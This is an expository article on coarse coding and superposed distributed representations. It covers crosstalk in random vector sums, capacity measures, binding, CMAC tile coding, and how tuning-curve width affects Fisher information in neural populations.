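# Coarse coding and superposed distributed representations in early neural network theory

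## Representing items by patterns over shared units

Coarse coding and superposed distributed representation are two related ways of representing information in a neural network, a collection of simple units joined by weighted connections. In both, a single unit helps represent many items, and the pattern of activity over many units distinguishes them. Researchers in neural networks, memory psychology and neuroscience worked out the theory between the 1960s and the 1990s. They showed that a network can represent or store more items than it has units, though the items interfere with one another to some extent.

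A unit is one model neuron, and its activity is a number. The most obvious way to represent items is to give each one its own unit. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart called this local representation in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the two-volume collection *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) gives the example of a computer keyboard, where each key stands for one character, leaving aside Shift and Control. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit belongs to the patterns of many items. The binary code that the computer uses internally for the same characters is distributed, because each binary digit is on for many of them.

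Hinton and his co-authors meant that representations are distributed within modules, not across the whole brain. Mental images and sentence structures would occupy different modules, while two images would be alternative patterns over the same units in one module. They granted that local representations are easier to understand and build. A distributed scheme is worth using only if it needs fewer units or does something a local one cannot.

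### Two meanings of "sparse"

A pattern can be called "sparse" when few of the N units are active while its item is present. Földiák measures this by the fraction of active units, which is 1/N in a strictly local code and about one half in what he calls a dense code. A situation can also be called sparse when only a few, say k, of the M items the network can represent are present at once.

In a local code, k items switch on k units. In a distributed code, the number of active units also depends on how many units each item uses and how much the patterns overlap. Suppose that units are either on or off and that each item switches on a random 2 percent of them. Ten items together then switch on 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, so the composite (several patterns combined into one) is much less sparse than each item's pattern. Földiák and Endres (2008) make the same point in *Sparse coding* about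 a visual scene, where the code for each object can be sparse or even local while the code for the whole scene is dense. If each item switched on half the units instead of 2 percent, ten items would switch on 99.9 percent of them, and different sets of ten would be almost indistinguishable.

Experimenters who record from one neuron at a time measure how few stimuli drive that neuron, which is slightly different from the sparsity of a pattern. The average of this measure over all neurons equals the average sparsity of the patterns when units are either on or off, but the two can differ when activity is graded.

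### How much do random patterns overlap?

A pattern over N units is a list of N numbers, or vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in N-dimensional space. Two patterns can be compared by their dot product, which is found by multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the products. Dividing the dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Michael Jordan's chapter on linear algebra in *Parallel Distributed Processing* explains why the dot product matters so much for neural networks. A simple unit multiplies each of its inputs by a connection weight and sums the results, so it computes the dot product of its weights with the incoming pattern. Reading out an item such as "chimpanzee" therefore means using a unit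 whose weights copy the item's pattern to measure how much of that pattern is in the current activity.

In a local code, all patterns are orthogonal, so no item interferes with the readout of another. But N units allow only N mutually orthogonal patterns. A scheme with more items than units must therefore let some patterns overlap, and the interference between items depends on how much their patterns overlap.

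Patterns chosen at random over the same large set of units usually overlap very little. Suppose each item's pattern consists of +1s and −1s chosen by coin toss. At any one unit, two such patterns are equally likely to agree or disagree, so the product of their values is +1 or −1 and averages zero. Over N units, the sum of these products has variance N. Dividing the sum by N, the product of the two vectors' lengths, gives an overlap with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√N, as Andrecut (2018) derives in *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics*. For 1,000 units, the standard deviation is about 0.032.

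A large codebook (the list of patterns that stand for the items) contains many pairs, and some will overlap more than the typical pair. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the probability that a given pair of N-dimensional patterns overlaps by α or more, in either direction, at no more than 2·exp(−Nα²/2). *MIMONets* (2023), a paper on networks that process several inputs at once, calculates this bound for vectors less than 70 degrees apart, an overlap of about 0.34. The bound is 0.785 with 16 dimensions, which is too loose to be useful, but falls below 0.05 with 64.

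*A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing, 2020) extends the bound to all pairs in a codebook. The probability that at least one pair among M patterns overlaps by α or more is at most M²·exp(−Nα²/2). For example, 10,000 random patterns over 1,000 units form about 50 million pairs, and the probability that any of them overlaps by 0.2 or more is at most 0.21. This bound is loose, and a normal approximation gives a probability nearer 1 percent. With 2,000 units, the bound is still 0.21 for more than 200 million patterns. The number of nearly orthogonal patterns grows exponentially with the number of units, and the modern account of superposition in trained networks, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), starts from this fact.

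### Reading one item out of a sum

Now add k of these random patterns together, unit by unit, into one composite. To find out whether a given item is in the composite, take the dot product of the item's pattern with the sum and divide by N. If the item is there, its own pattern contributes exactly 1. Each of the other k − 1 patterns contributes its small accidental overlap, with variance 1/N, and since these contributions are independent their variances add. So

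readout = 1 + crosstalk, where the crosstalk has mean 0 and standard deviation √((k−1)/N).

When an item is absent, the signal is 0 instead of 1, and the crosstalk comes from all k patterns and has standard deviation √(k/N).

With N = 1,000 and k = 10, the two standard deviations are 0.095 and 0.100. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between the means, is therefore at least five standard deviations from each. The table continues the calculation for 1,000 units and a codebook of 10,000 items, using a normal approximation.

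| Items in the sum (k) | Standard deviation, absent item | Chance that an absent item passes 0.5 | Expected false alarms in the whole codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 3 in 10 million | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 2 in 1,000 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 57 in 1,000 | about 560 |

When the repertoire is ten times larger than the number of units, ten items can be superposed with almost no error. With a hundred items, it is not feasible to list everything in the sum, though it might be possible to check whether one particular item is present.

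This dependence on the task is easy to overlook. Andrecut concludes that 1,000 dimensions can hold sets of up to 375 members with better than 90 percent precision. The figure seems to be a mistake, because 0.375 is the standard deviation at which his precision falls to 90 percent. Squaring it gives k/N, the ratio of members to dimensions, so the limit is about 140 members. Even that limit assumes a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. With a codebook of 10,000 items, the same threshold returns about 127 of the 140 true members along with some 900 false ones.

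Simulations agree with the arithmetic. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) reports that members of a sum of random 256-dimensional vectors became nearly indistinguishable from non-members when the sum contained more than about 80 vectors. The formula gives a gap of less than two standard deviations between the two means at that size.

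The results so far concern typical sums, but Thomas and colleagues also prove a guarantee for every possible sum. The halfway threshold never errs on sets of up to s items if no two patterns overlap by as much as 1/(2s). A codebook whose overlaps stay just under 0.2 meets this condition for sets of two. For sets of ten, overlaps must stay below 0.05, and the same bound on random patterns then requires 16,000 units instead of 1,000. The guarantee is more demanding because in the worst case all the overlaps add in the same direction and crosstalk grows like k, whereas accidental overlaps mostly cancel and it grows like √k. Which calculation is right depends on whether the items that occur together are unrelated.

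### Four counts that share the name "capacity"

Claims about the capacity of distributed representations are hard to compare because the word covers at least four quantities.

If only one pattern is present at a time, N on/off units can distinguish N patterns in a local code and 2ᴺ in a dense one. A sparse code with exactly 10 of 1,000 units on has about 2.6 × 10²³ patterns. Such large capacities are mostly irrelevant in practice. Földiák and Endres note that only about 40 binary neurons are needed to give each moment in a lifetime its own pattern.

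Another is k, the number of items present together, which is limited for a different reason. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) explains that a random codebook used for one item at a time makes errors only when two items happen to share a pattern. Once two patterns are superposed, crosstalk becomes the source of error, and the codebook must be much smaller to limit it. Földiák lists the number of simultaneous items as unlimited for local codes, several for sparse ones and one for dense ones. The limit for dense codes assumes on/off units, nearly all of which would be switched on by ten dense patterns. The sum above can hold ten because it keeps a graded value at every unit. Even with graded values, capacity is limited. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) puts the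 limit at about half a bit of retrievable information per neuron, so the total grows only linearly with N.

The third count, P, concerns patterns that are not active. A network can store a pattern by changing its connection strengths, so that part of the pattern later brings back the rest, or so that one pattern calls up another. Hinton and colleagues stress how different this is from ordinary computer memory. An inactive pattern has no particular location, and each connection helps to store many patterns. Földiák reports that an associative memory can hold far more pairs if the patterns are sparse than if they are dense, because each sparse pattern carries less information. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, make the more cautious claim that sparse coding can raise storage capacity in some such networks,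 and that how generally it does so depends on the model.

Finally, the choice of patterns limits how many classifications a single readout unit can learn. Hinton and colleagues give an example in which distinct patterns are not enough. One unit represents each letter in each position of a three-letter string, and a readout unit must fire for the words *wig* and *leg* but not for *weg* or *lig*. All four strings have different patterns, but the weights for *wig* and *leg* together add up to w + i + l + e + 2g, and so do the weights for *weg* and *lig*. If both words exceed the threshold, at least one non-word must exceed it too, so no choice of weights works. Adding units that respond to the letter pairs *wi* and *le* solves the problem without requiring one unit per word.

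### Overlap as generalization

The string *wig* shares letters with *weg* and *lig*, and a unit's connections have the same effect for every string that uses the unit. This sharing is a problem, but it is also the main attraction of distributed representations.

Hinton and colleagues give the example of someone learning that chimpanzees like onions, after which most people would think it a little more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose a readout unit for "likes onions" learns the fact by adding the chimpanzee pattern, divided by N, to its weights. The chimpanzee pattern now produces a readout of 1. The gorilla pattern produces a readout equal to its overlap with the chimpanzee pattern, perhaps 0.6 if the two animals have similar patterns, and an unrelated item produces about 0.03, positive or negative. The new fact spreads to gorillas through the same dot product that appeared above as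 crosstalk, with no further mechanism. Whether this is called generalization or interference depends on whether the spread is wanted, and orthogonal patterns would eliminate both.

Further learning can also correct this spread. If the network learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, its estimate for gorillas should fall again, though not necessarily to its original level. Besides being similar, the patterns must include one group of units that is in the same state for all apes and another that distinguishes the apes. Learning about the other apes then weakens the connections from the common group, and liking onions becomes associated with the part of the pattern specific to chimpanzees.

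A local scheme can imitate some of this if the designer adds a process that spreads activity between units for similar concepts. Without that process, changing the connections of a chimpanzee unit does not affect the gorilla unit. Hinton and colleagues admit that the process makes the two schemes hard to distinguish, because in both, activating one concept turns on many units.

Random patterns keep crosstalk small and make the mathematics easy. But as Földiák and Endres point out, similar items are no more likely than others to share units when codewords are random, so nothing useful generalizes. Useful generalization requires patterns whose overlaps follow the similarities that matter for the task. Hinton and colleagues count finding such patterns among the hard unsolved problems of the approach. The problem is easiest for quantities such as position in space, where neighbouring values nearly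 always call for similar responses.

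## Coarse coding: locating a point with large overlapping receptive fields

Suppose a network must represent the position of a dot on a square. A simple approach uses one group of units for the x-coordinate and another for the y-coordinate, with each unit covering a narrow interval. A dot then switches on one unit in each group. Hinton and colleagues define the accuracy of a code as the number of different patterns it generates as the dot moves a standard distance. Accuracy here is proportional to the number of units. With 1,000 units split evenly between the two groups, a dot crossing the square from left to right generates 500 patterns.

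This code becomes ambiguous when there are two dots. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) switch on the same four units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁), so the pattern does not show which x goes with which y. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. A conventional computer solves it by storing both coordinates of a dot in the same record, which a network of units does not have.

Another form of the problem arises even with one dot at a time. If a readout unit must fire for (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but not for (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁), no choice of weights works, for the same reason that single-letter units cannot separate *wig* and *leg* from *weg* and *lig*.

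### Units for combinations

The remedy in both cases is conjunctive coding, in which a unit responds to a combination of values. For example, units for the letter pairs *wi* and *le* and a unit for a final *g* can each connect to a readout unit with a weight of 1. If the readout unit has a threshold of 1.5, *wig* and *leg* activate it with a total input of 2, while *weg* and *lig* supply only 1 and do not. Hinton and colleagues think it is hard to specify in advance how many elements a conjunction should join, and would prefer a learning procedure that determines the number.

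Conjunctive coding has another drawback besides the extra units it needs. Hinton's *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems* (1981) discusses a model of reading in which the H in FISH and the H in CHIP activate different units, because each unit stands for a letter in a particular position. This lets each H support the right word, but it fails to capture what the two have in common. Separate units for shape and position would use the same shape unit for every H, so anything learned about the letter would carry over, but they could represent only one letter at a time. Later researchers looked for algebraic ways to bind values without a unit for each combination.

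The most direct conjunctive code for dots on a square divides it into small, non-overlapping zones and gives each zone a unit. Two dots in different zones no longer cause confusion, but 1,000 units make a grid of only about 32 by 32, so a dot crossing the square generates 32 patterns instead of 500. With N units in a space of D dimensions, accuracy grows only as the Dth root of N. In six dimensions, 1,000 units distinguish about three values along each dimension.

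### Why larger zones locate a point more accurately

A local code of this kind uses its units inefficiently when few dots are present. An on/off unit conveys one bit if it is on half the time, but only about 0.011 bits if it is on one time in a thousand. Coarse coding makes each unit active more often by giving it a larger zone that overlaps the zones of many other units.

Suppose each of N units responds when the dot lies inside that unit's circle of radius r, and the circles' centres are scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1. As the dot crosses the square in a straight line, the pattern of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a circle. The line passes through every circle whose centre lies within a distance r of it, and normally crosses each circle's edge twice. These centres occupy a strip of width 2r, which contains about 2rN centres, so the dot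 crosses about 4rN edges. Accuracy is therefore proportional to N·r.

With 1,000 units and a radius of 0.1, the dot produces about 400 patterns as it moves. Halving the radius halves the number of patterns to about 200, although each unit gives more precise information about the dot's position. The circles of radius 0.1 divide the square into roughly 126,000 regions, nearly all with a unique pattern, compared with 1,000 for the local code. Because the centres are random, the regions vary in size, so 400 is an average and the dot travels farther between some pattern changes than others.

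| Code with 1,000 units | Patterns generated across the square | Two dots at once |
|---|---|---|
| Separate x and y units | 500 | Pairing lost |
| One unit per small zone | about 32 | Separable if in different zones |
| Circles of radius 0.1 | about 400 | Separable if well apart |

In D dimensions the circles become balls, and the centres within r of the line fill a cylinder instead of a strip. The length of the cylinder is fixed, and its cross-section is a ball of D − 1 dimensions, whose volume is proportional to r^(D−1). Therefore

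accuracy ∝ N·r^(D−1).

Hinton and colleagues give the example of a short edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe. Doubling the radius of the zones multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, with no extra units. In one dimension the exponent is zero, and Hinton points out in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that broad receptive fields do not improve accuracy. This is because N intervals on a line have 2N ends whatever their length.

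In the 1981 paper, Hinton derives the same law by fixing the accuracy and working out how many units it requires. Two points a small distance s apart have different patterns only if some zone contains one and not the other. The centres of such zones lie in two thin crescents, each with a volume proportional to s·r^(D−1). Larger zones have larger crescents, so the number of units needed falls as 1/r^(D−1). He admits that the argument is hard to turn into a formal proof, because how far r must exceed s depends on the number of dimensions.

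### A worked example with shifted grids

The code is easier to follow with regular grids than with the random circles that make the law easy to derive. A local code for a square of 30 by 30 fine cells, numbered from 0 to 29 in each direction, needs 900 units. Hinton's lecture replaces them with three overlapping grids whose cells are three fine cells wide. *Value Cell Encoding Strategies* (Sullins, 1985) gives the rule for arranging such grids, which is to shift each grid diagonally by one fine cell relative to the last.

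For a dot in column 14, row 7, dividing 14, 15 and 16 by 3 and rounding down gives its columns in the three coarse grids, which are 4, 5 and 5. Dividing 7, 8 and 9 in the same way gives rows 2, 2 and 3. The dot therefore switches on units (4, 2), (5, 2) and (5, 3), one in each grid. Each of these units covers nine fine cells, but only the dot's cell is covered by all three. With these shifts, the coarse columns add up to the fine column (4 + 5 + 5 = 14), and the coarse rows add up to the fine row (2 + 2 + 3 = 7).

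Each grid has about 100 units, so the code needs about 300 instead of 900. The exact total is 342, because the shifted grids need an extra row and column at the edges. In D dimensions, cells w times as wide as the fine ones require w grids, each with 1/w^D as many cells, which reduces the number of units by a factor of w^(D−1). For w = 3, that factor is 3 when D = 2 and 243 when D = 6.

If one dot lies in column 14, row 6, and another in column 14, row 8, together they switch on all three units for the cell between them in row 7. The pattern of active units is then the same whether or not a third dot lies in that cell.

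### What limits the size of the zones

This phantom dot illustrates the difference between accuracy and resolution. In his lecture, Hinton defines accuracy by how far a point must move before its representation changes, and resolution by how close two points can be and still be distinguishable. The shifted grids detect when a single dot moves by one cell, but they fail to resolve dots two cells apart. Units that count the dots in their zones would help, because one coarse unit would have an activity of 2 without the middle dot and 3 with it. Hinton and colleagues think counting works for a few nearby points but not many.

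Their rule of thumb is that the diameter of the zones should be about the same as the distance between points that are present together. Each additional point therefore reduces accuracy. If k points are spread evenly through a space of D dimensions, the distance between neighbours is proportional to 1/k^(1/D). Setting r to this distance makes accuracy proportional to N/k^((D−1)/D), which on a square is N/√k, so quadrupling the number of points halves the accuracy. When there are as many points as units, the expression reduces to the Dth root of N, which is the accuracy of the local code. The advantage of coarse coding therefore depends on few points being present at once.

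Points that fall at random are often closer together than evenly spread ones. Sullins simulated shifted grids with 128 fine cells along each dimension and counted an error whenever two points shared any coarse cell. With coarse cells 11 fine cells wide, four points gave a 10 percent chance of error in two dimensions. In eight dimensions it took about 2,000 points, but the code would need nearly four billion units. With coarse cells 64 wide, half the width of the space, the numbers fell to two and eight points. This criterion is stricter than necessary, since two points can share a coarse cell without creating a phantom, but the results still support the conclusion that large coarse cells suit only a few points.

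Sullins also tested a hybrid that keeps separate fine units for each coordinate and adds one coarse grid to show roughly which values go together. By his count, it holds up to four times as many points as coarse coding. This comparison is too favourable to the hybrid, because he counts an error in it only when two points share a cell of the coarse grid. Two points in different cells of the same coarse column can exchange x-coordinates without changing any unit's activity, so the binding problem returns. With cells 11 wide in two dimensions, about one random pair in six is ambiguous for this reason, which already exceeds his 10 percent limit.

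Coarse coding is also limited by how the rest of the network uses the code. In the example with 1,000 circles, about 31 units are active at any position, and moving the dot by one average step changes only one of them. A readout unit that sums its inputs will therefore respond almost identically to the two positions, unless the network puts a large weight on the single unit that distinguishes them. Hinton and colleagues conclude that coarse coding is useful only if the required effect of a point is roughly the average of the effects its neighbours require. They expect this to hold for nearly all spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, and the scale at which it fails sets a maximum size for the zones. The network could avoid this limit by first recoding the position into finely tuned units, but it would then need all the units that coarse coding saved. Hinton and colleagues also warn that representations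 tend to become coarser as they interact, and suggest that units may need to inhibit one another to counteract this.

Finally, the zones must be smaller than the space. A circle of radius 1.5 centred anywhere in a square of side 1 covers the whole square, so its unit is always on and carries no information. Hinton and colleagues consider this limit of little interest because the others take effect first. That is reasonable in two dimensions but less so in higher dimensions. In a 1981 paper, Hinton considered features with seven dimensions (three for position, three for orientation and one for size) and 100 distinguishable values on each, which makes 10¹⁴ possible features. Zones ten times as wide reduce the number of units by a factor of a million, but that leaves 100 million. Zones 50 times as wide should reduce it to 6,400, but at that width each shifted grid needs three cells along each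 dimension instead of two to cover the edges, so the actual total is about 107,000.

### CMAC and tile coding

Hinton set out the accuracy argument in 1981 and developed it in a 1984 technical report, which the 1986 chapter drew on. In *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, Albus (1975) had already used overlapping grids in the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller (CMAC), a system for controlling robot arms. The signal to each joint depends on the positions, speeds and loads of many other joints, and Albus thought solving equations for all of them was impractical. CMAC stores the signals in a table instead. Each input selects a set of overlapping cells, each with an adjustable weight, and the signal is the sum of the selected weights.

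In Albus's two-dimensional example, each input selects four cells, one from each of four grids shifted along the diagonal, and no two inputs select the same four. Albus wanted overlap so that a movement learned in one position would generalize to similar positions but not to distant ones. The diagonal shift makes this generalization uneven, because one step along one diagonal changes one of the four cells, while one step along the other can change two.

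Ten input variables with 30 values each have about 590 trillion combinations, and even coarse cells would be too many to store. Albus therefore assigned the cells to a much smaller memory by a fixed pseudorandom rule, called hashing. If each input uses 20 of 2,000 memory locations, two unrelated inputs share no location 82 percent of the time, one location 16.5 percent of the time, and three or more only 0.1 percent of the time. With 20,000 locations, they share none 98 percent of the time. Hashing keeps accidental crosstalk low, but 2,000 weights still cannot store more than 2,000 independent values. The method works only if the robot needs just a small part of the table or the signals vary smoothly.

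Albus also encountered the problem of neighbouring inputs that need different outputs. Training CMAC on one input disturbs what it has learned for similar inputs. He called this learning interference and compared it to people forgetting when similar stimuli require different responses. Repeated training on both inputs can overcome the interference by building up large weights on the few cells they do not share. He reports in *Data Storage in the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller*, also from 1975, that training converges if the control function is sufficiently smooth.

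CMAC's method, now called tile coding, is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The program estimates how good a situation is by adding the weights of the tiles that contain it, one from each grid. Mitchley, in *Upper bounds on the performance of discretisation*, classes this as a form of coarse coding. Tile coding became a test of whether such programs could generalize at all in continuous spaces after Boyan and Moore reported a series of failures with other ways of approximating the estimates. Sutton (1995), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried the same control tasks using what he called sparse coarse coding, in which only a few units are active at a time. He obtained positive results on all of them and on a significantly larger task.

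Choosing a tile size still involves the compromise that Hinton described. In *Automated Mixed Resolution Tiling*, Scopes and Kudenko note that tiles that are too large degrade performance, while tiles that are too small give no benefit from generalization. A unit's zone can also be any set of items, not only a region of a continuous space. Rosenfeld and Touretzky analysed such codes for discrete symbols in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*.

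Sensory neurons typically respond to a much broader range of stimuli than an animal's accuracy would suggest. Hinton proposed in 1981 that this breadth increases the accuracy a limited number of neurons can achieve. The 1986 chapter makes a similar suggestion about the large receptive fields of neurons in the visual cortex, which researchers often interpret as a step towards recognizing an object wherever it appears. Both proposals measure accuracy by counting the receptive field edges that a moving point crosses, which assumes that every unit is either on or off and perfectly reliable. Real neurons respond in a graded and noisy way, so testing the idea requires a measure of accuracy that accounts for noise, such as Fisher information.

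## Broad or sharp tuning curves in neural populations

A neuron's tuning curve gives its average response to each value of a stimulus, such as the direction in which a bar moves. An on/off unit's response changes completely at the edge of its receptive field, however large the field is. But the broader a neuron's tuning curve, the less its average response changes when the stimulus changes slightly. Noise can hide such a small difference, because the number of spikes (electrical impulses) the neuron fires varies from one presentation of the same stimulus to the next. With broader curves, more neurons therefore respond to each stimulus, but each is less sensitive to small changes.

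### Fisher information and the effect of width

Fisher information measures how well noisy responses distinguish a stimulus from its close neighbours. A neuron contributes more if its tuning curve is steep at that stimulus, and less if its response is variable. If the noise in each neuron is independent, the contributions add up:

I = sum over neurons of (slope of tuning curve)² / (variance of response).

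By the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased estimate of the stimulus, meaning one that is right on average, cannot have a variance below 1/I. Its standard error is therefore at least 1/√I, so halving this minimum takes four times the information.

Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, derived how Fisher information depends on the width of the curves. Suppose N neurons have bell-shaped curves of width σ, with peaks spread evenly through a space of D dimensions. The neurons that respond to a given stimulus have peaks within a distance of about σ, so their number is proportional to N·σ^D. Each curve falls from its peak to nearly zero over a distance of about σ, so its slope is proportional to 1/σ and its contribution to 1/σ². Therefore

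I ∝ N·σ^D · 1/σ² = N·σ^(D−2).

The sum has a simple exact form for Gaussian curves and Poisson noise, in which the variance of the spike count equals its mean. If the space has volume 1, each neuron has a peak rate F, and we count spikes for a time T, then I = (2π)^(D/2)·N·F·T·σ^(D−2). With 100 neurons spaced around a ring of circumference 1, a peak rate of 20 spikes per second and a counting time of 100 milliseconds, curves of width 0.1 give I ≈ 5,000 and a smallest possible standard error of 0.014. Halving the width doubles the information and reduces the error to 0.010.

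Sharp tuning is therefore better in one dimension, width makes no difference in two, and broad tuning is better in three or more. The table shows the effect of doubling the width, alongside Hinton's result from counting receptive field edges.

| Dimensions | Fisher information | Accuracy with noise (√I) | Accuracy by Hinton's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.5 | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
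| 3 | × 2 | × 1.4 | × 4 |
| 6 | × 16 | × 4 | × 32 |

Zhang and Sejnowski showed that the rule holds for any shape of tuning curve, any distribution of spikes, and some correlated noise. The rule assumes that the curves are narrow compared with the space. *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces* (2004) extends their analysis to a bounded space, where narrow tuning is better in two dimensions as well as one. In three or more dimensions there is an optimal width, because curves much wider than the space, like Hinton's oversized circles, carry almost no information.

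### Why the exponent differs from Hinton's

Hinton's accuracy grows as N·r^(D−1), where r is the radius of a receptive field. The gap between the two laws comes mostly from what happens at the edge of the field. Suppose a neuron responds equally throughout a field of radius r, and its response drops to zero across a border of thickness b. Only neurons with the stimulus in their border contribute information. Their number is proportional to N·r^(D−1)·b and each contributes in proportion to 1/b², so

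I ∝ N·r^(D−1)/b.

Stretching a bell-shaped curve widens its border b in proportion to its radius r, which gives Zhang and Sejnowski's exponent, D − 2. If the field grows while its border stays the same width, the exponent is D − 1.

Hinton's units have no border, so the nearest equivalent here is a border as thin as the average gap between one neuron's edge and the next, which is proportional to 1/(N·r^(D−1)). The information is then proportional to the square of N·r^(D−1), so its square root scales in the same way as Hinton's accuracy. Broad receptive fields with sharp edges would therefore keep much of the advantage he described, but broad bell-shaped curves lose some of it.

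### The price in spikes

Broader curves also make the population fire more. In the Gaussian example, the expected number of spikes is (2π)^(D/2)·N·F·T·σ^D. Dividing the information by this number gives 1/σ² per spike, whatever the number of dimensions. Doubling the width in six dimensions yields 16 times as much information but uses 64 times as many spikes. If the total number of spikes is fixed, sharper tuning gives more information.

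The best tuning width therefore depends on what the brain has to conserve. Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik (2002), in *Optimal Short-Term Population Coding*, concluded that energy constraints, rather than the principle of efficient coding, must determine this width.

But spikes account for only part of a neuron's energy use. In *Homeostatic Adaptation of Optimal Population Codes Under Metabolic Stress*, Hung, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) attribute 22 percent to spikes and most of the rest to reversing the ion flows caused by incoming signals and leaks. They wanted to explain an experiment by Padamsey and colleagues on mice that had been short of food for a long time. Neurons in the visual cortex of these mice used less energy but fired about as many spikes as before. Their tuning curves became lower and wider, and the mice lost the ability to discriminate fine visual detail.

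Earlier models of optimal codes reproduced either the lowering or the widening of the tuning curves. Hung and colleagues obtained both by holding each neuron's average firing rate constant and limiting energy separately. In their solution, the curves become lower and wider by the same factor as energy falls. Halving the height doubles the width and cuts Fisher information to an eighth, before counting the extra noise in neurons short of energy. The factor of eight depends on the assumption that the curves move apart as they widen. With a fixed number of evenly spread neurons, the one-dimensional formula above gives a quarter. In either case, broad tuning in this model saves energy but reduces accuracy, whereas in Hinton's argument it increased accuracy.

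### Noise that neurons share

The sum over neurons is valid only if their noise is independent. Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, argued that the common belief that sharpening tuning curves is beneficial rested on faulty analysis or improper assumptions about noise. Whether narrow or wide curves are better depends on the covariance of the noise, which describes how the neurons' responses fluctuate together.

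Whether noise is correlated matters most when a network sharpens its own tuning. Neurons with broadly tuned input can acquire narrow curves by exciting neighbours with similar preferences and inhibiting the rest. Treating their noise as independent would suggest that the network had created information about the stimulus, which no processing of a noisy input can do. The interactions that narrow the curves also spread each input fluctuation across many neurons, and the resulting correlations must cancel any apparent gain beyond the information in the input.

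Suppose the input to the ring of 100 neurons jitters, so that on each trial the whole pattern of activity shifts as if the stimulus had moved, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Averaging over neurons cannot remove this error because it affects them all in the same way, and its variance adds to the variance from independent noise. Halving the width of the tuning curves then reduces the smallest possible standard error only from 0.024 to 0.022, and adding neurons cannot bring it below 0.02.

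*Information-limiting correlations* (Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues, 2014) notes that noise correlations in living brains tend to be positive and to increase with the similarity of neurons' tuning. But not all such correlations are harmful. *Limits of optimal decoding under synaptic coarse-tuning* (2026) analyses a population in which every pair of neurons shares the same amount of noise. This shared noise limits what a readout can recover if all the neurons respond to the stimulus in the same way. If their responses differ, the paper shows that a readout can cancel the shared noise by weighting each neuron by how far its selectivity departs from the average. The squared signal-to-noise ratio then grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

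### When there are only a few spikes

Fisher information describes only small errors around the true value of the stimulus. Bethge and colleagues showed that it is a valid measure of precision only if a neuron's spike count can vary over a large enough range during the time available. Consider the ring again, with curves of width 0.01 and a counting time of 10 milliseconds. The formula gives a smallest standard error of 0.014, but the whole population fires only 0.5 spikes on average and none on 61 percent of trials. Estimates on those trials can only be guesses, which raises the actual root-mean-square error to about 0.22. With curves ten times as wide, the Fisher information is a tenth as large, but the population fires about five spikes and the error is only about 0.06.

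In *Optimal Population Coding, Revisited*, Berens, Ecker and colleagues (2011) simulated a population of 100 neurons tuned to orientation. They calculated the error of an ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of the responses, for decoding times between 10 milliseconds and one second. The observer either estimated the orientation or decided which of two orientations was present. In both tasks, broad curves were better for short times and narrow curves for long times. Judged by Fisher information, however, narrow curves were better at every decoding time. Perceptual decisions can take less than 100 milliseconds and cortical firing rates are often low, so the short times are the realistic ones for many purposes.

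They also found why populations designed to maximize Fisher information do so badly. As such a population grows, its optimal tuning curves narrow, so only about three neurons respond to any stimulus, regardless of population size. These neurons separate neighbouring orientations very well. To distinguish two very different orientations, however, the observer must tell which of two groups of three neurons is active against background noise, and adding neurons elsewhere does not help. The error on this easy task stays above zero even in an infinitely large population.

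The effect of correlated noise also depends on decoding time. Correlations that increase with firing rate appeared beneficial at every decoding time when measured by Fisher information, but for the ideal observer they were worse than independent noise at decoding times below about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

### More than one stimulus

The σ^(D−2) rule also assumes one stimulus at a time. Suppose there are two stimuli a distance Δ apart, and each neuron's response is the sum of its responses to each. If Δ is much larger than σ, different neurons respond to each stimulus and the rule still applies. If the two are closer together, moving one has almost the same effect on the population as moving the other, so their separate positions become hard to estimate. For Gaussian curves and noise of constant variance, the smallest attainable variance of each position estimate, along the line between the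 stimuli, is 1.2 times its single-stimulus value when Δ equals σ, 3 times when Δ is half of σ, and 11 times when Δ is a quarter of σ.

For close pairs, this penalty grows as σ²/Δ². The useful information is then proportional to σ^(D−4) instead of σ^(D−2), so broad tuning improves accuracy only above four dimensions. Hinton's advice to keep receptive fields no wider than the distance between points therefore has a counterpart in noisy populations, but the limit is gradual. In six dimensions, some broadening beyond that distance still improves accuracy.

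### Grid cells

Unlike the neurons discussed so far, some neurons in the parietal lobe have receptive fields with several peaks. O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990), in *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, suspected that this would hinder coarse coding, because such a neuron responds similarly to stimuli in different places. Their simulations examined the placement of peaks, which matters because broad receptive fields do little to locate a point if they all peak in the same place. A network learned to report a point's position from 24 units with large receptive fields, and its error fell as more of those fields peaked away from the centre of the image.

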